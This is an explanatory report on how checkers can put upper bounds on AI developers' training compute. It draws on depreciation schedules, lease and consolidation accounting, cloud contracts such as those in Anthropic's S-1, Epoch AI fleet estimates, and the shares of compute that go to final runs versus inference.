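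For an upper bound, it is safest to count old chips until there is evidence that they are gone. SiliconANGLE expects chips to spend their first two years training leading models before moving to inference and less urgent work. If so, old chips are less likely to have taken part in a major training run, but they still could have. They may also generate synthetic data, and the compute used for that can count towards a newer model's total.

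### Fully depreciated chips may still be training models

A chip's book value can reach zero while the chip is still in daily use. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October 2026 that the company would probably keep using GPUs for some time after they were fully depreciated, because computing capacity was still scarce. Feeley (2026), in *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*, also quotes him as saying that even an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier.

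A checker who estimates a fleet from its book value will miss fully depreciated chips. A developer might list 10,000 six-year-old A100s at zero book value, yet at full speed they could perform 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days of 16-bit arithmetic, more than twice the European threshold.

Fully depreciated equipment also distorts the average-age formula, because it adds to accumulated depreciation but no longer to the annual charge. Suppose the company in the first example also has seven-year-old equipment that cost $3 billion. Accumulated depreciation rises to $6 billion while the annual charge stays at $2 billion, so the formula gives an average age of three years, when the true average is 2.6. If the company instead drops fully depreciated items from its totals, the formula gives 1.5 years because it leaves out the old machines. Amazon states in a footnote that its totals include fully depreciated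 items. A checker should look for a similar note in other companies' accounts, or ask for a list of everything with zero book value.

### Written-down chips may be running somewhere else

A write-down lowers the recorded value of equipment without moving or switching off anything. Rajgopal explains that US companies must test for a write-down when they no longer expect equipment to bring in enough cash to cover its book value, and that they usually test groups of assets together. If the company in the first example wrote its $9 billion book value down to $4.5 billion and kept the same remaining life, its annual charge would halve, even though every machine could still be training models.

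Equipment that leaves the register may have been sold. The seller can no longer train on it, but the buyer can, so a checker estimating the capacity of a whole country or industry should not subtract it. The buyer records a second-hand chip at age zero and at the price it paid, so a five-year-old chip that originally cost $30,000 might appear as a new asset costing $10,000. The average-age formula would then make the buyer's fleet look too young, and dividing the buyer's spending by the price of new chips would make the fleet look too small.

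Published sale proceeds don't help much in tracing these chips. Amazon reported $3.5 billion in 2025 from "property and equipment sales and incentives", which combines disposals of every kind with incentive payments. Rajgopal also notes that the market for used AI chips is thin and that prices swing with shortages, so even a separate figure for chip sales would be hard to convert into a number of chips.

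### Chips and other servers in the same total

The average-age method needs a group of assets with similar lives, and published accounts rarely provide one. Amazon combines all its servers and networking equipment into a single class, which had a recorded cost of $172.5 billion at the end of 2025. It reports accumulated depreciation and the annual depreciation charge only for all its property combined. Dividing the accumulated depreciation by the annual charge gives an average age of 4.2 years, but that average covers buildings with lives of up to 40 years as well as new accelerators.

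Microsoft also reports a single total for accumulated depreciation on its property and equipment, which rose from $93.7 billion in June 2025 to $111.7 billion in March 2026. It gives servers a useful life of two to six years, so an annual charge of $2 billion could represent equipment that cost between $4 billion and $12 billion.

Even a figure for servers alone could mislead. In the fleet of mixed ages, suppose the half that is two and a half years old is ordinary servers and the half that is six months old is accelerators. The average of 1.5 years is correct for the whole class, but it would overstate the accelerators' time in service by a factor of three.

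The recorded cost of an asset class is sometimes more useful than its depreciation. The recorded cost of Amazon's servers and networking equipment rose from $113.2 billion at the end of 2024 to $172.5 billion a year later, so the company added at least $59.3 billion of equipment during 2025, and more if it retired any. At least a third of the equipment it held at the end of 2025, by cost, was therefore unavailable for training in 2024, unless engineers used some of it before its official in-service date.

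## How is hardware counted when the developer rents it or an affiliate owns it?

Asset registers and depreciation schedules cover the equipment a company treats as its own, but some of the largest AI developers own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts Anthropic in this group and estimates that the company was using about 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At full 8-bit speed, that hardware could perform 1.8 × 10^28 FLOP in 90 days, about 180 times the threshold in California and New York. A bound based only on the chips Anthropic owns would be a tiny fraction of this and could lead a checker to reject a true claim about one of the company's models.

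Collecting other companies' records fixes the omission but creates a new risk, because two or three companies may list the same chip.

### Four roles for one chip

The legal owner holds title to the chip. A lessee has a contractual right to use particular equipment for a fixed term. The operator runs the data centre, which means supplying power and cooling and replacing failed parts. The user decides what the chip computes. One company can fill all four roles, or each can belong to a different company:

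| Hardware | Legal owner | Lessee of the chips | Operator | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPUs doing Google DeepMind's work | Google | None | Google | Google DeepMind |
| Nvidia chips at Abilene, Texas | Oracle | Depends on the contract | Oracle | OpenAI |
| Colossus 1, near Memphis, since May 2026 | SpaceX | Depends on the contract | SpaceX | Anthropic |
| TPUs bought by a financing vehicle | The vehicle | Anthropic | Depends on the site | Anthropic |

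A compute check is about the user, but asset registers mostly follow the owner and sometimes the lessee.

Epoch AI estimates that Abilene had about 510,000 H100-equivalents by March 2026. This hardware would appear in Oracle's register, not OpenAI's. Oracle's register would also include many chips that OpenAI can't use, because Oracle rents capacity to other customers such as ByteDance. Epoch estimates that only about half of the Nvidia computing capacity Oracle bought in the first three quarters of 2025 went to Abilene.

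A developer that owns a lot of hardware may still have trained a particular model on hardware it doesn't own. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that xAI, now called SpaceXAI, worked with Oracle in 2024 to train its Grok 2 model on 20,000 H100s. xAI owned none of those chips, which could perform 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days of 16-bit arithmetic.

### What lease accounting records

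American companies account for leases under a standard called ASC 842, and companies in most other countries use IFRS 16. Both define a lease as a contract that gives the customer control of an identified asset for a period of time in exchange for payment. The customer has control if it gets substantially all the economic benefit of using the asset and can decide how and for what purpose to use it.

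Many cloud contracts fail this test. If the provider can supply the promised capacity from any suitable machines, and benefits from being able to swap them, the contract has no identified asset. It is then a service, and the customer records the cost as an expense. A contract for a particular cluster that the provider can't swap may be a lease, whatever its title. SpaceX calls its contracts with Anthropic "Cloud Services Agreements", but they give Anthropic all of Colossus 1, so the accounting depends on the detailed terms.

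When equipment under a lease becomes available, the lessee records a "right-of-use asset" and a liability for the future payments. Before that date it usually records nothing on its balance sheet, although both standards call for a note about significant leases that haven't begun. A developer's accounts can therefore treat the same chip in very different ways:

| Arrangement | On the developer's balance sheet | Elsewhere in its accounts |
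|---|---|---|
| Chips it bought | The chips | Depreciation |
| Equipment lease in effect | Right-of-use asset and lease liability | Lease costs and future payments |
| Lease signed but not begun | Usually nothing | A note, if the amounts are significant |
| Lease of 12 months or less | Nothing, if the company uses an exemption | Short-term lease cost |
| Cloud service contract | Usually only prepaid or unpaid bills | Operating expense, often with a note on minimum payments |
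| Vehicle it must consolidate | The vehicle's chips and debt | Depreciation and interest |

The two standards differ mainly in how they present the cost. Under IFRS 16, a lessee depreciates almost every right-of-use asset and reports interest separately. ASC 842 still treats operating leases separately, and the lessee reports a single lease cost for them, so someone who looked only at depreciation could miss an American developer's leased chips.

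The lessor's accounts also depend on the type of lease. Under an operating lease, the lessor keeps the chip on its balance sheet while the lessee records a right to use it, so adding the two companies' assets counts the chip twice. If the lease is closer to a sale, the lessor replaces the chip with a receivable (money it expects to collect), and the chip may not appear among the machines either company lists as owned.

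### When a chip-owning vehicle joins the developer's accounts

A special-purpose vehicle is a separate company set up to hold particular assets and debts. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone have been arranging about $36 billion of debt for a vehicle that buys TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* traces the financing through the filings of Google, Broadcom, Apollo and the insurer Athene, and puts the debt at about $35 billion, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion.

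A company consolidates a vehicle when it includes the vehicle's assets and debts in its own accounts. It may have to do this even if it owns no shares in the vehicle. Under American rules, a company must consolidate a vehicle that depends on outside financial support if the company has the power to direct the activities that most affect the vehicle's financial results and has a potentially significant share of its gains or losses. The international standard, IFRS 10, similarly requires consolidation when a company has power over the vehicle, is exposed to its varying returns and can use that power to affect them.

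Anthropic decides what the leased TPUs compute, but that alone doesn't determine whether it must consolidate the vehicle that leases them out. The vehicle's results depend on whether Anthropic keeps paying rent and on what the chips are worth when the leases end. If another company controls the chips' resale and Broadcom absorbs most of the losses, Anthropic may not have to consolidate it. The case for consolidation would be stronger if Anthropic had the right to buy the chips cheaply or had promised to cover any fall in their value.

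Augment says the structure is reportedly meant to be off-balance-sheet. Even if the vehicle and its debt stay off Anthropic's balance sheet, a lease of more than a year would normally appear there once the chips are available. If Anthropic consolidated the vehicle, the chips would appear as its own equipment and the lease would disappear, since a company can't lease from itself. Anthropic could use the same number of chips in both cases.

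The vehicle may have the best hardware list, because its lenders have a strong reason to know exactly which chips secure their loans.

### Anthropic's commitments

In its S-1, the prospectus that American companies file before selling shares to the public, Anthropic gives unusually detailed information about how it rents hardware. It reports using Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic doesn't give the share of each type or its capacity in gigawatts.

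The largest commitments are in dollars. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* gives the figures from a confidential draft, and Tom's Hardware gives those from the public version:

| Supplier | Hardware or service | Confidential draft | Public S-1 | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | TPU equipment leases | $161.2 billion | $161.2 billion | Five-year leases, some capacity online in 2026 |
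| Google | TPU capacity | At least $111.1 billion | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Amazon | Cloud services, including Trainium | $110 billion | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| SpaceX | Nvidia GPU capacity | Up to $84.5 billion | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 |
| Microsoft | Cloud services | $31.4 billion | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 |

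Tom's Hardware adds up all the named deals, including others with Nscale, Lambda and AMD, and gets $782–807 billion. A Barron's article republished by Mint puts Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, plus $150–175 billion without fixed dollar commitments. The larger total apparently comes from a later version of the prospectus, since Tom's Hardware found the line for it blank.

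The gap between the two totals is wider than it looks because Tom's Hardware's sum includes $125–150 billion of estimated TPU purchases from 2028 and about $20 billion for AMD hardware, neither of which has a fixed price. Without them, the named deals come to $637 billion, about $264 billion less than the figure in Barron's. Data-centre leases, interest, and contracts that Anthropic mentions but does not describe could account for some of the difference.

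Very little of this money had bought computing by mid-2026. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, about 1% of the $900.9 billion. The Microsoft contract starts in November, and SpaceX expects to deliver its full capacity in December. Anthropic (2026) announced in April that it had signed for "multiple gigawatts" of TPU capacity, which it expects to come online from 2027. That capacity adds nothing to the bound for a model trained in the first half of 2026.

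Anthropic also reports each kind of contract differently. The Broadcom leases should appear on its balance sheet in stages, as the equipment becomes available. The cloud minimums appear in a note on purchase commitments, which rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion in June 2026. That note excludes equipment leases, so it omits the Broadcom leases, the largest single item in the table.

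Some payments are better evidence of access than others. Anthropic must pay Google the difference if its spending falls short of the minimum, so a payment could cover capacity that Anthropic never used. Nscale bills only for capacity it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted, so its invoices are good evidence of when access began. Most of the SpaceX money is less certain, because either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after the initial periods end in January and March 2027.

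### Traces in other companies' filings

Some suppliers disclose much more about Anthropic than others. Cape Fear Advisors counted 999 filings that named Anthropic between January and mid-July 2026, but most came from investment funds reporting their holdings. Only a few describe hardware or the buildings that will house it.

SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), describes an agreement under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with lower fees in May and June 2026 while capacity increases. TeraWulf, a data-centre company, disclosed a 20-year lease to Anthropic of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, for delivery in late 2027 and early 2028. The lease covers a site with power, and the accelerators will come from elsewhere. If Anthropic installed TPUs there that it leased through Broadcom, estimating chips from the site's power capacity and adding those in the equipment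 lease would count the same hardware twice.

Other contracts are very hard to identify in financial disclosures. Google and Amazon include their Anthropic deals in much larger totals. Broadcom named Anthropic in a press release about the TPU financing but called it "a customer" in the corresponding filing. CoreWeave announced a deal with Anthropic, reportedly worth about $6.8 billion, but Cape Fear Advisors found no mention of Anthropic in CoreWeave's 2026 filings. Nvidia told investors that "one AI research and deployment company" accounted for a meaningful amount of its revenue by renting from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI says this company is very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in those words.

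Revenue shares can limit an estimate of a developer's rented compute even when the customers are unnamed. CoreWeave reported revenue of about $2 billion in the first quarter of 2026, with 45% from its largest customer, 20% from the second and no more than 10% from any other. Epoch AI is almost certain that the top two were Microsoft and OpenAI. If so, Meta was spending at most about $200 million a quarter, or $800 million a year. That is roughly a third of the annual rate its CoreWeave contract implies, so Meta had signed for far more capacity than it could yet use.

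### Why rent is a poor guide to the number of chips

Dividing a developer's cloud bill by a rental price gives an estimate of its capacity. Epoch AI does this for Anthropic at the end of 2024, when it estimates that the company was spending at a rate of $3.58 billion a year. At $1.95 per H100-equivalent per hour:

3,580,000,000 / (1.95 × 8,760) ≈ 210,000 H100-equivalents

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The result depends heavily on the price, which varies a great deal. Epoch assumes that Meta pays only $1.20–1.50 per hour under its long contracts signed in 2025. Google, on the other hand, has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 GPUs, or about 280,000 H100-equivalents. That works out to about $4.50 per hour.

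The chip count implied by Anthropic's contract with SpaceX also depends on the assumed hourly price. At $1.35 per H100-equivalent, $1.25 billion a month would rent almost 1.3 million H100-equivalents, nearly all of SpaceX's mid-2026 fleet of about 1.4 million. At $4.50, it would rent about 380,000. The lower count fits the known hardware much better, since Anthropic took all of Colossus 1, which has about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and only part of Colossus 2. Rent should be used to estimate the number of chips only when neither the contract nor the provider's records give it.

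Developers sometimes get compute without paying cash rent. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A#2* (2026), an amended prospectus, SpaceX agreed in April 2026 to give the software company Cursor access to a GPU cluster. In return, Cursor would contribute staff, data and technical knowledge. Searching Cursor's accounts for cloud bills could miss this hardware.

### Who owns Colossus 2?

Epoch AI describes Colossus 2 as jointly owned with outside investors and attributes it to xAI only for simplicity, whereas SpaceX's prospectus lists "full ownership of training infrastructure" among the strengths of its AI business. Reuters' *SpaceX reveals Musk company links, from Cybertrucks and jets to stock investments* reports that SpaceX disclosed $20 billion of lease obligations for AI infrastructure, involving xAI and the investment firm Valor Equity Partners.

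Equipment can also stay on a developer's balance sheet even though an investor may hold legal title. This happens when a sale and leaseback "fails" because the seller keeps too much control, for example through certain rights to buy the equipment back. American accounting rules then treat the money the seller receives as a loan. In *SpaceX S-1*, an online forum discussion of the filing, one commenter quotes a $9 billion item for AI infrastructure "recorded as failed sale-leaseback transactions". The quotation is second-hand and should be checked against the filing.

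SpaceWar puts the recorded value of SpaceX's servers and networking equipment at $23.85 billion. SpaceX's balance sheet may include some chips that an investor also considers its property, so adding the investors' lists to SpaceX's could count those chips twice. However, excluding everything SpaceX leases could omit chips that train its Grok models. Joint ownership of Colossus 2 doesn't change the site's computing capacity, and a checker needs to know only which company's work each part was running.

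### Epoch's estimates for five developers

Epoch AI tries to count hardware by user. It estimates the capacity available to each developer for research, training and inference, including chips that may be idle at times, and leaves out chips that a parent company rents to others. Its estimates for December 2025, in H100-equivalents, are:

| Developer | Median | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
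| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's fleet and an estimated share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | A power estimate by OpenAI |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's fleet and an estimated share |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Known data centres |

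OpenAI disclosed that it was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch converts this into a number of chips much as it does for CoreWeave. The biggest uncertainty is whether the 1.9 gigawatts covers only computing equipment, which Epoch considers 90% likely. If it also covers cooling and other building systems, the power available for computing would be lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the main estimate based on power. For the end of 2024, the two estimates are further apart, at 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power.

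The evidence for Anthropic is weaker. OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and a company raising money has a reason to understate a competitor's capacity. But 1.4 gigawatts is about 74% of OpenAI's power, while Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch suggests this may be because Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips. Epoch assumes that Trainium2 chips used about half of Anthropic's power, and estimates an average of 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt.

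Physical sites give some support. Epoch estimates that an Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equal to 470,000 H100s. Another in Mississippi had about 200,000 H100-equivalents, probably also for Anthropic. The S-1 allows a further check. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, or $17.9 billion a year at that rate. If it had at least 1.19 million H100-equivalents throughout that period, it paid at most $1.72 per hour for each, which is plausible for a fleet with many Trainium chips and TPUs. The price would be $2.43 at the bottom of Epoch's range and $1.19 at the top, so the spending doesn't narrow the range much.

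For SpaceXAI, Epoch counts 554,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 1 and the first part of Colossus 2, plus about 61,000 elsewhere. Epoch's documentation gives a total of 635,000 (range 587,000–787,000), slightly higher than the table's, and includes a one-in-three chance that some of the next part of Colossus 2 was already running.

It is ambiguous whether a developer's total should include chips that run its finished models for a cloud company's customers. Anthropic pays for this compute and books all the revenue, so Epoch includes it. OpenAI didn't pay for the chips that Microsoft used to serve its models, and Epoch probably leaves them out. The choice could change either developer's total by 10% to 25%. It matters less for a bound on training compute if the developer couldn't have moved its own training work onto those chips.

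### Laboratories inside larger companies

The AI laboratories at Google and Meta share their parent companies' fleets with cloud customers, advertising systems and other products. Epoch starts with about 4.98 million H100-equivalents owned by Google and estimates that 69% were in operation at the end of 2025, or 3.42 million. Google has disclosed that about half of its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business. Epoch assumes that DeepMind's models accounted for 35% of that half and that DeepMind accounted for 57% of the rest:

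0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 0.46

This share of the operating fleet comes to about 1.58 million H100-equivalents. Epoch says the two assumed shares involve significant guesswork and considers anything from a third to two-thirds of Google's fleet plausible.

Epoch estimates that Meta had about 1.72 million H100-equivalents in operation and that Meta Superintelligence Labs used roughly half of them. The lab may also have rented capacity, for which the median estimate is 91,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch based the split partly on offhand remarks by analysts on a podcast and on Meta's statement that most of its 2025 capital expenditure would support its core business.

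These allocations are useful for estimating what a laboratory used, but they are too low for an upper bound. Google could move chips from advertising to DeepMind without signing a contract or recording a sale. A bound for DeepMind should therefore include Google's whole operating fleet, minus the hours that outside customers controlled. If outside customers controlled all of the 65% of cloud capacity that Epoch doesn't attribute to DeepMind, about 2.3 million H100-equivalents would remain, almost 50% more than Epoch's estimate for DeepMind. If some of that 65% ran Google's own services, the bound should be higher.

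### Counting by access

Ownership gives the wrong answer for Anthropic, and payment gives the wrong answer for Cursor. Access works for both. For each accelerator, the checker counts the time during the training period when the developer could have run its own training work on it, regardless of who owned it or how the accounts classified the contract. The upper bound becomes

B = Σ Hᵢ × aᵢ

where Hᵢ is the peak speed of chip i and aᵢ is the number of seconds for which the developer had access to it. The sum includes each physical chip once, preferably identified by serial number. When several companies share a cluster, the checker divides its chip-hours among them.

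In an invented example, a developer trains a model over 90 days using H100s from four sources. It owns 2,000. A financing vehicle buys another 10,000 and leases them to the developer, which can start using them after 30 days. A cloud company has 20,000 and reserves 12,000 of them for the developer throughout. A second cloud company has 5,000 and rents all of them to the developer for ten days. During the last 30 days, the developer sublets 3,000 of its leased chips to a startup.

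| Source | Developer's chip-days | Others' chip-days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own chips | 180,000 | 0 | 180,000 |
| Financing vehicle | 510,000 | 90,000 | 600,000 |
| First cloud company | 1,080,000 | 720,000 | 1,800,000 |
| Second cloud company | 50,000 | 400,000 | 450,000 |
| **Total** | **1,820,000** | **1,210,000** | **3,030,000** |

At the 16-bit peak, the developer's share gives a bound of 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The chips it owns would give only 1.5 × 10^25, so a checker with no other records would wrongly reject a true claim of 10^26. Adding up everyone's lists would cause the opposite error. The developer's accounts would show the 10,000 leased chips as a right-of-use asset and the vehicle would list them too, so they would be counted twice. The total would be 47,000 chips, which over 90 days would give 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for an exaggerated claim of 3 × 10^26 to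 pass.

The table also provides a test for omissions and double counting, because the shares in each row must add up to the total time those chips existed and were available. If the vehicle and the developer both claimed the 600,000 chip-days, that row's total would exceed the time available.

### Short-term rentals

A ten-day rental is easy to miss because it leaves nothing on the quarter-end balance sheet and won't appear in a list of contracts in force on the last day of training. At $2 per chip-hour, renting the 5,000 chips in the example would cost $2.4 million, a trivial amount in a large developer's accounts. Yet in ten days those chips could perform 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP of 16-bit arithmetic, over 40% of the European threshold.

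Anthropic, one of the largest developers, disclosed that it buys short-term compute, usually at a higher price per unit, when demand exceeds its capacity. The checker should ask for every cloud invoice that covers any part of the training period, then ask the providers for the number of chips and the hours of access. If a contract lets the developer use up to 5,000 chips, the bound should include all 5,000 unless the provider's logs show that fewer were available.

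### Capacity sublet to others

Subletting moves access from one company to another, often in the middle of a training run. Epoch AI assumes that SpaceXAI used all of Colossus 1 until Anthropic's contract began in May 2026. For a run from March to July, the chips would count towards SpaceXAI's bound at first, then be divided between the two companies while Anthropic's capacity increased, and finally count towards Anthropic's bound. Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, but this doesn't change the count, because SpaceX would get the chips back only when the notice expired.

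Google will soon both rent TPUs to Anthropic and rent GPUs from SpaceX under its own contract. A bound on Google's training compute should subtract the TPU hours that Anthropic controls and add the GPU hours from SpaceX. Neither figure would appear in Google's register of owned chips.

Wrongly leaving out sublet chips is a more serious mistake than wrongly including them. If the checker in the example forgot to subtract the 90,000 chip-days that the startup used, the developer's bound would be about 5% too high, which is safe. If the checker then tested a claim by the startup and left out the same chip-days, the startup's bound would fall by 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which could be all the compute it had.

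Some contracts may let an owner run its own work on rented chips when the customer isn't using them. Unless logs show who used the hours the customer left idle, the checker should include them in full in each company's upper bound. An estimate of the two companies' combined capacity should include them only once.

A claim about a model's training compute can cover work by more than one company. SpaceX has acquired Cursor, and their teams develop models together. If Cursor's engineers trained part of a Grok model on chips reserved for Cursor, a count based on SpaceXAI's access would omit those chip-hours, even though they are part of Grok's training compute. The checker should establish which companies contributed to the model, apply the access rule to each, and add the results.

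## How much of a fleet goes into a single training run?

A single training run uses only some of a developer's chips for part of the year, so an upper bound that counts every chip the developer could use can be a hundred times higher than the compute behind any one model. With rough values for the share of chips and the share of the year, a checker can judge whether a gap between the bound and a claim is ordinary.

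### From the whole fleet to one run

Take 100,000 H100s in service for a full year, which gives 876 million chip-hours and a 16-bit bound of 3.12 × 10^27 FLOP. The shares in this example are invented:

| Step | Share kept | Chip-hours left |
|---|---|---|
| Chips not serving customers | 60% | 526 million |
| Of those, chips at the site of the run | 50% | 263 million |
| Of those, chips on this run, not on experiments or unreleased models | 70% | 184 million |
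| Of those, chips working, not idle or broken | 95% | 175 million |
| 90 days out of 365 | 24.7% | 43 million |

The run gets 4.9% of the year's chip-hours, the same as 20,000 chips working for 90 days. Assuming 35% utilisation, its training compute is

3.12 × 10^27 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.95 × 0.247 × 0.35 ≈ 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The bound is 58 times the compute used in the run, although none of the shares is extreme. The smallest share, the fraction of the period that the run lasted, is also the easiest to remove. A checker who knows the run's dates can calculate the bound for those 90 days alone, which lowers the ratio to 14.

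The shares can be multiplied only if each one is a fraction of what the previous step left. The 50%, for example, is half of the research chips, not half of the fleet. Breakdowns are easy to count twice, because if the developer averaged utilisation over the whole run, including restarts, the 35% already accounts for them and the 95% should be left out.

In a growing fleet, the timing of a run matters as much as its length. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You traces Anthropic's spending from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If a fleet quadruples steadily over a year, 14% of the year's chip-hours fall in the first quarter and 39% in the last. A run that takes a fifth of the fleet for 90 days would therefore get almost three times as much compute in the last quarter as in the first.

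The idle share depends on where the chip count came from. Five percent is plausible for machines already in use, but a count based on sales also includes chips in warehouses and unfinished buildings. Figures in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) imply that about 20% of the computing capacity sold worldwide by the end of 2025 was not yet running if installation takes one quarter, and about 40% if it takes two.

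### How much research spending goes to final runs

Outsiders can rarely see how a developer divides its research chips between experiments and final runs. The best evidence comes from Denain and Wu, who estimated the split for OpenAI and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, in a March 2026 study for Epoch AI. The two Chinese companies had disclosed their research compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

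| Company | Period of spending | Research compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Neither Chinese company disclosed what its final runs cost, so Denain and Wu estimated it. They divided each model's estimated training compute in FLOP by the chip's peak speed and an assumed utilisation to get chip-hours, then multiplied by a rental price. They then compared the total with research spending from a period that started and ended one quarter earlier, because a developer pays for most of the work on a model before releasing it.

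The estimated cost of a run depends heavily on the assumed utilisation and price. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% utilisation for pre-training. At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, a run of 10^24 FLOP on H800s would then cost between $1.2 million (35% utilisation at $1.50) and $5.6 million (15% utilisation at $3.00). Denain and Wu ran 50,000 simulations with different combinations, applying the same price and pre-training utilisation to every model within each simulation. This is sensible because a company that pays a high price for one run probably pays it for the others too, so the errors would not cancel across runs.

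One video model, Hailuo 02, has a large effect on MiniMax's result. MiniMax didn't publish enough information to determine the model's training compute precisely, and Denain and Wu estimate that it cost $18 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. When they leave out the whole Hailuo family, MiniMax's share drops from 22.6% to 12.2%, with an interval of 6.4% to 23.5%, which implies that the other models cost about $17 million. Adding Hailuo 02 back would raise the share to about 16% if it cost $5 million and 48% if it cost $51 million.

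Denain and Wu point out that 12.2% is too low an estimate for MiniMax's other models, because it excludes Hailuo's final runs but includes the research behind Hailuo in the total. Hailuo brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue in 2025. If it also used 32.7% of the research compute, the share for the remaining models would be about 18%.

The simulation does not account for some uncertainties. Z.ai owns and leases some equipment, but its disclosed figure covers only the computing services it bought from others. Any research on its own machines would make the true total higher and the 12.3% too high. The period covered by MiniMax's figure is also uncertain. A separate Epoch AI comparison of company spending gives almost the same amount, $142 million, for only the first nine months of 2025. If the shorter period is correct, a full year of research cost more than Denain and Wu assumed. Adding another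 quarter at the same average rate would lower the 22.6% to about 17%.

Matching each model to the right months is harder when spending rises quickly. The same Epoch comparison puts Z.ai's research compute at $183 million for the first half of 2025, which leaves about $33 million of the $216 million for the previous half-year. Moving the window by one quarter could change the total substantially.

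Denain and Wu also consider whether a company behind the leaders should spend a larger share on final runs, since it can copy ideas that others have already tested. MiniMax fits this theory, and Anthropic has reported that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models, which would be one way of learning from a leader. Z.ai doesn't fit, because its share is close to OpenAI's. The data cover only three companies and have wide error ranges, so a checker shouldn't assume a particular share based on a developer's size.

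### How much compute serves customers

Research is itself only part of a developer's compute. Anthropic's S-1 gives two of the figures needed to work out how large a part, and Tom's Hardware estimates the others:

| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Amount | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $8.95 billion | S-1 |
| Serving customers | $2.38 billion | S-1, as cost of revenue |
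| Free access to Claude | At most $0.64 billion | Tom's Hardware's estimate |
| Training, research and internal use | At least $5.93 billion | Tom's Hardware's estimate |

The last line is the total minus the two lines above it. It includes Anthropic's own use of Claude, so not all of the $5.93 billion is for developing models. Serving customers accounts for at most 27% of the total. *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder*, on the Swedish business site Dagens PS, relays a similar figure of about 25% from the Financial Times. The article attributes the rest to research and training, which overlooks free access and internal use.

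This share can change quickly. In the first half of 2025, serving customers accounted for up to 44% of Anthropic's compute spending. For 2025 as a whole, Epoch AI estimates $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for inference, which makes inference 40% of the total. The $2.7 billion is derived from a reported gross margin, and Epoch calls its Anthropic figures somewhat speculative, but they fall between the S-1's figures for the two half-years.

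Other developers divide their compute very differently. In the same comparison, inference took 21% of the combined research and inference spending at MiniMax and 5% at Z.ai. In *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cites Epoch AI for an inference share of roughly a quarter at OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's 2025 split at about half and half. Patel believes inference now takes about half of the company's compute or more, but he gives no data for 2026.

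No public figure shows how much of Anthropic's research spending went to final runs. If the share was between OpenAI's 9.6% and MiniMax's 22.6%, its final runs in the first half of 2026 together cost between $570 million and $1.3 billion, or 6% to 15% of its compute spending. Any single model would account for less.

A checker can't use these percentages to identify which chips are for research and which are for customers. Anthropic's filing describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so the same accelerator may serve customers and run experiments at different times. The 27% is an average over six months of use and spending. Anthropic could still put far more than 73% of its chips on training for a few weeks, and an upper bound has to allow for that.

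### Why a share of spending is not a share of FLOP

Suppose a developer spends 10% of its research budget on final runs and 90% on everything else, and pays the same price for every chip-hour. The final runs achieve 30% utilisation and the experiments, which use chips less fully, achieve 15%. The final runs' share of the FLOP is then

(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.15) ≈ 18%

So 10% of the spending pays for 18% of the operations. A checker who read OpenAI's 9.6% share of spending as a share of FLOP would probably underestimate the compute used in the final runs.

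To estimate a run's compute from the upper bound, a checker needs the run's share of chip-hours and its utilisation. The run's share of spending is a fair substitute for its share of chip-hours if the developer pays similar prices for all its capacity.

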